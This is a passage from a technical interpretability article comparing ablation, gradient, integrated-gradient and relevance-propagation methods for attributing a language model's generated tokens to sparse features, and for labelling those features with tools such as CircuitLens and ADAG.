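The first sum is the change in what the head copies, and the second, which CircuitLens omits, is the change in where the head attends.

Suppose that, at "meant", a head gives "cuts" an attention weight of 0.5. If the head copied everything at "cuts" in full, the war feature's contribution would add 4.8 to the logit of "war" and the rest would add 3. The frozen score is 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4. But suppose the attention weight would be only 0.25 without the feature. If nothing else the head copies affects "war", the head contributes 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9 with the feature and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 without it, so the true effect is 3.15. A feature that only redirected attention would have a frozen score of zero.

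Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they traced how a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in their results. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain.

How much freezing attention matters probably varies by behaviour. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers steered a model's refusals while holding all attention scores fixed, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. This suggests that freezing attention loses little of the effect on refusal, but other features, such as Liu and Deng's attention-directing features, work largely by changing the attention scores that freezing holds fixed.

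Freezing also removes a feature's smaller effects on the rescaling factors. If the MLP outputs are fixed, it also removes every effect the feature has by activating neurons in later layers.

### Saturation

A gradient is the slope at the feature's current activation, and it can be near zero even if removing the feature would have a large effect. This is called saturation.

Take a token with a probability of 0.999, and suppose a feature adds 6 to its logit. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit is $1-p = 0.001$, so the first-order estimate of the feature's effect is 6 × 0.001 = 0.006. Removing the feature in fact divides the odds by $e^6$, from 999 to about 2.48. The probability falls to 0.71, and the log-probability by

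$$\ln 0.999 - \ln 0.712 \approx 0.34$$

The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 50.

Using the logit or the log-odds as the target avoids this, because neither flattens out as the probability nears one. The score is then 6, the correct value for both.

Changing the target doesn't fix saturation inside the model. If an attention head gives one token a weight $a$ of 0.999, the slope of that weight with respect to the attention score is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.001. Small changes to the score therefore barely affect the weight, though a large change might shift the head's attention to another token. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that earlier work found that attribution patching misses effects of this kind.

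### Integrated gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method Nguyen used on input words, can also deal with saturation. Instead of taking the slope only at the actual activation, it averages the slope over the whole range from the baseline:

$$\text{IG}_i(s \to t) = (z_{i,s}-\beta_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}}\bigg|_{\beta_i + \alpha(z_{i,s}-\beta_i)} d\alpha$$

If only this feature changes along the way, the integral equals $m_t(z_{i,s}) - m_t(\beta_i)$, exactly the result of removing it.

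In practice, researchers add up the slopes at a limited number of points. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, at one tenth of the activation, two tenths and so on up to the full value. In the saturated example, these points give 0.26. Using one point at the middle of each of the ten intervals gives 0.335, much closer to the true 0.34, because the slope changes fastest near the baseline.

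Running ten backward passes for one feature is wasteful, because a single run without the feature gives the exact effect of removing it. The method saves time only when it moves many features from their baselines together. The scores then add up to the effect of removing all the features at once, but a feature's score may differ from the effect of removing it alone. For example, the previous section described two features that could each add the full 2.4 to "war". Removing either one changes nothing, but by symmetry each gets a score of 1.2. This score is more useful than the effect of removing one feature when looking for features that have the same effect.

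### Relevance propagation

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In code, this mostly means telling the software to treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

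| Part of the model | Ordinary calculation | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Divide by the vector's size | Hold the size constant |
| Activation function | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ in many models | Hold $\sigma(x)$ constant |
| Attention | Weighted sum of earlier vectors | Hold the weights constant |
| Gated MLP | Multiply two signals | Halve the gradient |

The activation function shows why this can help. A neuron that computes $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, outputs 1.76 when its input is 2 and zero when its input is zero, so setting the input to zero lowers the output by 1.76. The true slope at 2 is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2.18, which overestimates the drop. RelP uses 0.88 as the slope and gets exactly the right drop, 1.76.

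But a single feature usually supplies only part of a neuron's input. If removing it lowers the input from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1.03. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 1.09 and RelP predicts 0.88, so the gradient is closer in this case.

The halving rule involves a similar trade-off. If a gated MLP multiplies two signals, 3 and 2, to get 6, multiplying each signal by its gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving gives each a score of 3, and Arora and colleagues prove that the scores then add up to the output. But a feature that supplies all of one signal gets a score of only 3, even though removing it would lower the product by 6. RelP is therefore good at dividing an output among its causes, but whether it agrees with ablation needs to be tested.

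### How well the estimates match real interventions

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP with 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Anna". They replaced parts of the model's activity with values from a copy of the sentence that had the names swapped, then correlated the measured effects with the estimates. The table shows four of their eight models, with the ordinary gradient's correlation first and RelP's second.

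| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. It was much less accurate on Qwen2 7B, the largest model, than on the others. A high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all double the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them. These runs left out the rule for attention, so they don't measure how much freezing the attention weights reduces accuracy.

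Arora and colleagues compared RelP with Integrated Gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. They used subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked the model's neurons by score, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP beat Integrated Gradients in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten, but it brought no improvement for residual-stream SAE features.

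The advantage was smaller for larger parts of the model. On a public benchmark for ranking connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP had an average error of 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching. Two versions of Integrated Gradients had 0.10 and 0.16, and a random ranking had 0.74.

The methods can also agree closely. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and Integrated Gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for a grammar task in a 1-billion-parameter model.

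None of these tests removes individual SAE features, and the effect of doing so is what output-centric attribution tries to predict. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed individual features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the SAE's error in place and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Among removals that had any effect, the plain gradient correctly predicted whether the log-probability would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

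In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. Removing another feature barely changed the probability, although the subtracted vector was four times as long. Gradient estimates from one backward pass had closely predicted both results.

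The team also steered with features to test how far the straight-line estimate holds. For small steps, the median ratio of real to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. At a step as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted direction of the effect was still right for nearly all features. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Ablating a feature never changes it by more than its own activation, so ablation mostly stays within the range where the estimate works.

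Predicting the direction of an effect is easier than finding the most influential feature. With steps the size of the highest activation, the feature with the largest estimate also had the largest real effect in 16 of 28 sets of candidates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found larger errors for bigger components, mainly attention heads. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest real effects was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. In GPT-2, the gradient understated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranked 27th by estimated effect instead of 7th.

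Most of the error was traced to the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component therefore fails.

Their remedy is to add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. This lowered the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in the best case, but raised it from 22% to 47% in another, where the change in activation was too large for a single step. Taking five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%. In the saturated example above, the second-order term would raise the estimate only from 0.006 to 0.024, still far from 0.34.

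On factual questions, the error for Pythia 410M was 69% with the plain gradient, 64% with the five-step correction and 64% with Integrated Gradients applied to each head separately. These results are hard to explain, because the two slower methods should converge on the measured effect with enough steps. Either the slope changes very abruptly between steps, or the estimates and measurements were for slightly different interventions.

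The method may not work for some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is much better for ordinary language models and SAE features, but it covers only one layer in each of four models, so a new model or dictionary needs a new check.

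### Attribution graphs

The CircuitLens calculation estimates a feature's effect on a logit, but it can also estimate the feature's effect on another feature. Ameisen and colleagues use these feature-to-feature effects to build attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another to produce an output.

They start with a replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoder features take the place of the MLPs. For the prompt they want to study, they freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors and add back whatever the transcoder missed. If each feature wrote to only one layer, the influence of feature $i$ at position $s$ on a later feature $j$ at position $r$ would be

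$$A_{i,s \to j,r} = z_{i,s}\; e_j^{\top}\, J_{s \to r}\, d_i$$

This is the CircuitLens formula with the target feature's encoder vector $e_j$ in place of the unembedding vector. $J_{s \to r}$ stops at the layer where feature $j$ reads its input. For a cross-layer feature, we sum one such term for each layer the feature writes to before that point.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: features, input tokens, transcoder errors and output logits. The influences on a feature add up to its value before thresholding. One backward pass from a feature gives the influence of every earlier node on that feature. About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

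A graph can include some of the influence that the frozen score leaves out. Suppose the war feature also adds 2 to a "say war" feature, which has an activation of 3 and adds 0.3 to the logit of "war" per unit. This path adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the logit, on top of the war feature's direct contribution of 2.4. But thresholds can make this sum wrong. If "say war" switches off below 1.5, removing the war feature leaves it at 1 before the threshold, so it turns off and the logit loses its full contribution of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 instead of 0.6.

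Ameisen and colleagues liken the replacement model, with its errors added back, to a Taylor approximation, which is right at one point and can be wrong elsewhere. To check a graph, they raise or lower a feature in the real model and see whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results were "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library includes tools for such checks.

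Arora and colleagues ran a similar check on a graph of neurons. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas and sorted 23 neurons into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, "state", had no such effect. The team chose a steering strength for each group, which made the test easier to pass.

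### What each method costs

Ablation needs one forward pass for each feature at each source position and gives that feature's effect on every later token. Backpropagation needs one backward pass for each target token and scores every feature at every position. A third option, forward-mode differentiation, carries a small change at the source forward through the layers. Like ablation, it needs one pass for each feature at each source position and covers all later tokens, but it gives only slopes.

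| Passes needed | 1 feature, 200 tokens | 25,000 features, 1 token | 25,000 features, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Backpropagation | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Forward-mode differentiation | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

Here, a feature that is active at several positions counts once for each.

Backpropagation takes far less compute for searching through many features. But ablation is the best choice for finding which of 200 generated tokens one known feature influenced, since it takes a single pass and includes every route through the model. Forward-mode differentiation takes about as much compute as ablation, so it is mainly useful for finding what a feature could do per unit of activation, or for computing a frozen score for many tokens at once.

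A researcher who doesn't need a separate score for each token can add up the log-probabilities of a whole completion and run one backward pass from the total, much as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do at OpenAI. If the feature made one token more likely and another less likely by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the result.

More accurate gradient methods can lose their compute advantage over patching. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction takes two backward passes per component. Integrated Gradients with ten steps per attention head would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task on an 8-billion-parameter model. Patching a component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so for a short list of features, removing them makes more sense than refining the estimates.

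Removing some features can also improve the scores of the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on any one prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They measured a small sample that included components with both high and low estimates, took the median error, and shifted all the other estimates by that amount. They used their remaining measurements on the components with the highest estimates. On the neurons of Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the highest estimates.

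Errors in estimating a component's effect also tended to recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%, without new measurements. The team estimates that within a few thousand prompts, the corrections save more computation than it takes to learn them.

For a single text, a researcher can use one backward pass per token to rank the features, then remove the highest-scoring ones along with a random sample of the rest. The sample shows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, and it can reveal influential features with low gradient scores.

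## Highlighting influenced tokens and describing the feature from them

Ablation and gradients both produce a score for each generated token. To describe a feature from these scores, a researcher has to decide which are high enough to count, repeat this for many texts, and work out what the chosen tokens have in common. CircuitLens automates all of these steps, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested it on transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B.

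### How CircuitLens builds a description

1. Sample 100 texts that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly.
2. Cut each text off at the token where the feature is most active, and let the model write 15 more tokens.
3. Score the feature's effect on the logit of each new token, using the gradient formula from the previous section.
4. Keep the tokens with unusually high scores.
5. Find the earlier tokens that switched the feature on, and mask everything except those tokens, the activating token and the influenced tokens.
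6. Group the texts by what switched the feature on.
7. Have a language model describe each group, then merge the descriptions into one.

Many labelling methods use only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which can hide its other uses. A plain random sample would contain few strong activations, because nearly all activations are weak. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore sort the activations into 20 bins and sample texts by weight. Each text in a bin of $n$ texts has a weight of $1/n^{0.9}$, so the bin's total weight is $n^{0.1}$. If one bin holds 10,000 weak activations and another holds 10 strong ones, their total weights are about 2.5 and 1.3. The first draw is then about twice as likely to come from the weak bin, instead of 1,000 times as likely.

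To find what activated the feature, they score each pair of an attention head and an earlier token by how much it contributed to the activation. They keep the pairs with a high z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a score is above the average.

The grouping starts with a list, for each text, of the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. The similarity of two texts is the number of items their lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of five items that share three have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43. A clustering algorithm then groups similar texts and leaves out those that fit nowhere. The results depend on its settings. For one feature that activates on colour words, the texts formed a single group at one setting. At a stricter setting, they split into white clothes and green or black containers, while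 a grey mouse and some white flowers fitted neither group. The grouping does not use the influenced output tokens, so texts in the same group can have quite different continuations.

The labelling model receives only the unmasked fragments, with marks showing the gaps. Its instructions are to look for repeated words and punctuation before considering meaning, and to answer in one sentence of under 20 words. If there is no clear pattern, it should answer "No concept found".

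### From "on" to "the basis of"

The paper's main example is feature 91 in layer 21, or L21F91. It activates on "on" and on certain verbs, which would give a labelling model little to work with. The influenced tokens are much more informative:

| End of the text, with the activating token last | Influenced words in the continuation |
|---|---|
| "shall be conducted on" | "the basis of" |
| "stars in NGC 5286 on" | "the basis of" |
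| "were identified" | "from" |
| "is proposed" | "based on" |

The feature seems to lead the model to state what something is based on. The next token alone would not show this. In the first two texts, the next token is "the", which could come before almost any noun. In the third, the model continues with "using the 2MASS survey" and does not write "from" until the next sentence, nine words after the activating token.

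The highlights don't show that the model needed the feature to write these phrases. For example, "of" is nearly certain after "on the basis" even without the feature, but its logit can still get a high score.

In another example, feature L21F612 activates on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the" in texts about anatomy and influences the names of body parts the model generates, such as "knee" after "flexion in". A labelling model given only the activating words would have to infer the topic from the surrounding text.

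### Which layers influence the output, and how far ahead

Features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the generated tokens, and those that do usually influence only the first one. In deeper layers, most influence is still on the first generated token, but some features, such as L21F91, influence several.

The early-layer result may come partly from the method, because the CircuitLens score omits effects that pass through later neurons if the later MLP outputs are held fixed. The ADAG method of Arora and colleagues lets influence pass through the MLPs. They often found the first layer's strongest neuron at an earlier position than the prediction, and the average distance from the prediction was larger in early layers than in late ones.

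Arora and colleagues use "locality bias" to mean the assumption that a feature's role is visible at the token where it activates. They found the same problem on the input side. For 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they measured how much of the activation came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

ADAG's distances are consistent with the finding that most influence falls on the next token. CircuitLens starts from a feature and measures how far ahead its influence reaches, while ADAG starts from a prediction and finds the strongest neuron at any position. At the 100th token of a text, there are 99 earlier positions and only one local one, so the strongest neuron can easily be at an earlier position even if most neurons mainly influence the next token.

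Scoring tokens further ahead takes longer. For 1,000 features, analysing the inputs takes about 8 hours on one A100 GPU. Scoring 15 new tokens adds an estimated 12 hours, because each token needs its own forward and backward pass. Ablation would probably be faster, since one extra pass over the finished text would score all 15 tokens.

### Whether output tokens improve the descriptions

Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated their descriptions with FADE, a framework in which language models test a description in four ways:

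- **Clarity**: whether texts written from the description activate the feature.
- **Responsiveness**: whether the feature is more active on texts that match the description than on others.
- **Purity**: whether the feature activates only on matching texts.
- **Faithfulness**: whether changing the feature makes the described concept more or less common in what the model writes.

The table gives averages over the ten layers tested. The small dataset has 24 million tokens, sampled across the whole activation range. The large one has 2.3 billion, sampled only from the strongest activations. MaxAct* is a standard method that labels features from their activating texts.

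| Score | Small data, inputs only | Small data, with outputs | Large data, inputs only | Large data, with outputs | MaxAct*, large data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Responsiveness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Adding the influenced tokens made little difference. Clarity rose most in layer 21, from 0.41 to 0.52 on the small dataset, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 on the large one. Most of the improvement over MaxAct* therefore comes from the input side of CircuitLens.

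Clarity, responsiveness and purity measure how well a description predicts when the feature is active. Output tokens can improve these scores only indirectly, for example by showing which uses of "on" matter. Only faithfulness directly tests a statement about output, and it is close to zero for every method.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to the transcoder. A transcoder feature adds only a small part of one MLP layer's output, and other parts of the model often perform the same function, so changing one feature rarely has a visible effect on the text. They suggest changing groups of features instead. This explanation is consistent with the earlier result that steering with MLP features works less well than steering with residual-stream features. But a description that is wrong about the output would also score near zero, and this test can't distinguish the two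 cases.

Liu and colleagues use a more sensitive test, which looks at changes in logits instead of generated text. They steer with the feature and collect the tokens whose logits rise or fall. A judge model then marks the tokens that fit the description:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{rises that fit the description} - \text{falls that fit the description}}{\text{all rises}}$$

Suppose a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" scores (3 + 2)/6, or 0.83. The broader "words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it scores (3 + 2 − 2)/6, or 0.5. On 100 features, the agent's descriptions averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The agent had an advantage because it could revise its descriptions using this same score.

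Standard labelling methods can miss that a feature is mainly about output. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand the explanations that Delphi, a widely used library that labels features from activating texts, gave for 50 features from one Gemma 2 SAE. They judged 19 inadequate. In 7 of these, the feature appeared to be about predicting the next token, but the explanation described only the inputs. The sample is small and comes from a late layer, where output features are common.

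Common tests also favour descriptions of the inputs that activate a feature. In Delphi's detection test, a language model uses an explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature. For feature 11, a human expert's explanation that it anticipates words related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input pattern scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could steer with features to find their effects on output, but it rarely steered because the results didn't raise its scores.

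### Including words the model didn't write

CircuitLens scores only the tokens that the model generated. ADAG scores each neuron's contribution to the logits of the five most likely next tokens, again as activation times gradient. This distinguishes a neuron that raises the generated token's logit relative to the others from one that raises them all.

Arora and colleagues average these contributions over a group of similar neurons and rescale them to whole numbers from −10 to 10. One language model describes the pattern, and another predicts the scores from the description and the candidate tokens alone. The correlation between the predicted and real scores measures the quality of the description.

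Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups of neurons that researchers had hand-picked from Llama's answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". For output contributions, a human expert's descriptions scored 0.648 on average and the describing model's scored 0.812. For inputs, the two were almost equal, at 0.779 and 0.774. The describing model had an advantage because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and they kept the one with the highest score. The output test also used the same model to write the descriptions and to predict the scores, so it may have favoured that model's own way of describing neurons.

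They then ran the full method on a set of questions about state capitals, sorting the neurons into 64 groups without human help. To test the labels, they set each group to zero and recorded the new probabilities for the Dallas question:

| Group set to zero | "Austin" | Largest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | not reported |
| "capital city first token" | 0.2% or less | "Texas", 93.4% |
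| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | "Texas", 1.2% |

The first two results fit their labels well. Removing the neurons that promote capital cities makes the model output the state's name, and removing those for Dallas and Texas makes it much less certain which state the question is about.

The word "not" in a label marks a group that suppresses something, and the evidence for these labels is weaker. The Dallas results include 11 such groups. Setting a group to zero raised the probability of "Austin" for five of them, left it the same for three and lowered it for three. Some of the labels concern other places, so there is no reason to expect a rise every time. But two of the three decreases came from groups labeled "not[direct capital answers]" and "not[major city capitals]", for which one would expect a rise. Most of the changes were tiny, and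 a label based on many questions may not fit every one.

A simpler method is to have a language model group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a model did this using only the features' descriptions, and found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. This shows that the groups make sense to a reader, but their labels still need a causal test. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo ran 45,596 interventions on groups of cross-layer transcoder features. They report that the labelled groups had the predicted effects in all four areas of factual knowledge they tested.

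### Choosing a threshold

A highlight turns a score into a yes-or-no answer, so the choice of threshold can change the description. There are three common types.

A fixed cut-off is the easiest to interpret. If the other logits stay the same, a cut-off of 0.5 on the logit increase selects tokens whose odds the feature multiplied by at least $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. But the same cut-off may highlight half the text for a strong late-layer feature and nothing for an early-layer one.

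ADAG keeps a neuron only if its contribution exceeds 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. If those logits are 20, 18, 17, 16 and 15, the sum is 86 and the cut-off is 0.43. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged but raise the cut-off to 0.68, so a neuron that passed before could now fail.

An outlier score adapts to each feature, but it breaks down on short texts. Among $n$ scores, the highest possible z-score is

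$$z_{\max} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is about 3.6 for 15 tokens, however large the effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a cut-off of 4 or 4.5 to pick promoted tokens from a whole vocabulary. The same cut-off could never highlight anything in a single 15-token continuation. They don't give a cut-off for generated tokens, and anyone using z-scores there should pool the scores from many texts.

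A token can also be an outlier when the feature barely influenced it. If one token scores 0.05 and the other 14 score zero, that token's z-score is 3.6, although the feature changed its odds by only 5%. Requiring a minimum effect as well as a high z-score excludes such tokens. This rule still misses a feature that influences all 15 tokens equally, because none of them is an outlier.

The quality of the resulting descriptions can also guide the choice of threshold. Arora and colleagues tried several thresholds for highlighting input tokens and compared the descriptions each produced. They got the best descriptions by choosing the strictest threshold that still highlighted at least one piece of text. They didn't run this comparison on output tokens.

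### How many highlights are false

An attribution score has no sampling error, since computing it twice on the same text gives the same number. Here, a highlight is false if unrelated features of similar size often produce scores at least as high.

Suppose 1% of uninfluenced tokens pass the threshold. If the scores are independent, the chance of at least one false highlight in a 15-token continuation is

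$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

CircuitLens scores 100 continuations (1,500 tokens) for each feature, so one would expect about 15 false highlights per feature, or 15,000 across 1,000 features. If a feature truly influences 30 of its 1,500 tokens and the threshold selects 24 of them, the labelling model receives 24 real highlights and about 15 false ones. These are hard to tell apart because the rest of the text is masked.

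*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the mistake on a language model with random weights and finds many parts whose activity appears to track whether film reviews are positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes such results. But some effects are larger than chance and still no larger than in a random network, so the paper also recommends comparing results with those from networks known to lack the mechanism.

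For highlighted tokens, other features active at the same position provide a suitable comparison. If $b$ of $R$ comparison features score at least as high on a token, the feature's p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 comparison features, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) uses the same formula for attention heads in image-and-text models, and its results show why 20 can be too few. In one test, the scores of random sets of heads ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, and the researchers repeated part of the test with 250 random sets instead of 20.

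Correcting for 15 tokens makes this harder. Dividing the usual limit of 0.05 by 15 gives 0.0033, which needs at least 299 comparison features, and often only about a hundred are active at a token. Comparing maximum scores takes fewer, an approach that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses to correct for testing many features at once. For highlighted tokens, it would work like this:

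1. Choose 99 other features that are active at the source position and add vectors of similar length.
2. Score each on all 15 tokens and record its highest score.
3. Use the fifth highest of these 99 maximum scores as the threshold.

A score above this threshold has a p-value of at most 5/100, because at most four comparison features can match it. If the threshold were 0.42 in the earlier example "The fare cuts meant war again", "war" would be highlighted with a score of 2.4, while "again" (0.2) and "meant" (0.08) would not. A feature no more influential than the others would get a false highlight in about 5 of 100 texts. With backpropagation, the comparison adds almost no computation, because each backward pass already scores every feature.

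The threshold is strict because some comparison features may also influence the text. If a "say war" feature is among them, it raises the threshold for the war feature even though both helped produce the word. A researcher could instead allow some false highlights and limit their share. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) did this to find SAE features related to sentiment. With a limit of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 features, so about 13 of them may be false. Such a limit suits a labelling model, which can still find a pattern if a few examples don't belong.

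Comparisons like this work well in practice. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 SAE features that were much more active than usual before a particular token. A feature passed if removing it harmed the prediction of that token more than other predictions, with a z-score above 1.96. The researchers ran the same test on comparison features that were active about as often and as strongly. The chosen features passed in 45% of cases and the comparison features in 0.5%. Random variation alone would produce about 2.5%, so the cut-off gave fewer false positives than expected in this test.

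### Negative scores and unhighlighted tokens

Scores can be negative, so highlights should use two colours, one for each direction of influence, with separate thresholds. Highlighting by absolute value would make tokens the feature promoted look the same as tokens it suppressed.

Negative scores on generated text also give a misleading picture of what a feature suppresses. If a feature strongly suppresses "route", the model will rarely write "route", so there will be few chances to highlight it. Any negative highlights will be on words the model wrote despite the feature. Scoring the most likely alternatives, as ADAG does, shows more of what the feature suppresses.

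A missing highlight means only that the token's score didn't pass the threshold. The feature may still have had a small effect on the token, shared its effect with another feature, or acted through a route that the method leaves out. Tokens that the researcher never scored, such as those after the fifteenth, should look different from tokens with low scores.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows how much a negative result can depend on the test. When the researchers activated features where they were normally off, instead of removing them, the share that passed rose from 45% to 65%, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. They also tried the removal test on directions chosen to have a strong effect on the token. The test detected 90% of these in two layers of a small model, but in two layers of a larger one, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so little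 can be concluded from a feature failing the test there.

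## Following influence through a longer text

A feature active in the prompt can affect words hundreds of tokens later by two routes. Later attention heads can read what the feature added, or the feature can change an early word that shapes the rest of the text. A fixed-text score for a later word includes only the attention route.

### A reply that opens with "Sure"

In an invented example, a model receives a borderline request, and half of its replies open with "Sure". Replies with this opening comply 95% of the time, and other replies comply 5% of the time, so overall compliance is

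$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

A feature at the end of the prompt adds 1 to the logit of "Sure" and does almost nothing else. Removing it multiplies the odds of "Sure" by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and the probability of that opening falls from 50% to 27%. Compliance becomes

$$0.27 \times 0.95 + 0.73 \times 0.05 \approx 0.29$$

The feature therefore accounts for 21 percentage points of compliance. But in a reply that opens with "Sure", that first word scores 1 on the logit, or 0.62 on the log-probability, and every later word scores about zero, including the instructions that make the reply compliant.

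The score for "Sure" doesn't measure how much the rest of the reply depends on that word. If 99% of replies opened with "Sure", removing the feature would again lower its logit by 1, but compliance would fall only from 94.1% to 92.6%. If both openings led to the same kinds of reply, compliance wouldn't change.

The two routes can be separated with a little algebra. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of opening $y$ and $q(y)$ the share of replies with that opening that comply, and let $p'$ and $q'$ be the same quantities without the feature. Then

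$$\sum_y p\,q - \sum_y p'q' = \sum_y (p - p')\,q + \sum_y p'\,(q - q')$$

The first sum is the effect through the opening, and the second is the effect on the rest of the reply once the opening is fixed. In the example, the second sum is about zero. A researcher can estimate $q$ by forcing each opening and letting the unmodified model write the rest. The split isn't unique, because using $q'$ in the first sum and $p$ in the second gives the same total.

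### From the prompt to the model's own words

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured how long a prompt keeps its direct influence on Qwen3 4B's answers to ambiguous factual questions. They multiplied each prompt feature's activation by its gradient on the centred logit of each generated token, then summed the absolute scores. The total was highest for the first one or two tokens and declined gradually. At position 31, it was still more than half its peak.

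CircuitLens found that most features mainly influence the next token. The two results are compatible because different prompt features can matter at different points in the answer. For each pair of generated tokens, Cho, Roh and Kim compared the 100 highest-scoring prompt features. Nearby tokens shared many of them, but tokens more than about ten positions apart shared no more than tokens from different answers to the same question.

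These scores don't count earlier generated tokens as a source of influence. When the team recomputed the scores with them included, the prompt had the larger share at first, but the two shares were about equal around position 25. By position 30, the prompt had about 45% and the generated text about 55%.

The crossover point probably depends on the length of the prompt. One question in the study has only ten words, so the answer soon becomes longer than the question. The recomputed scores also come from only five answers to each of 40 prompts. They add up absolute values, so features that promote a word and features that suppress it both raise the total, even where their effects cancel.

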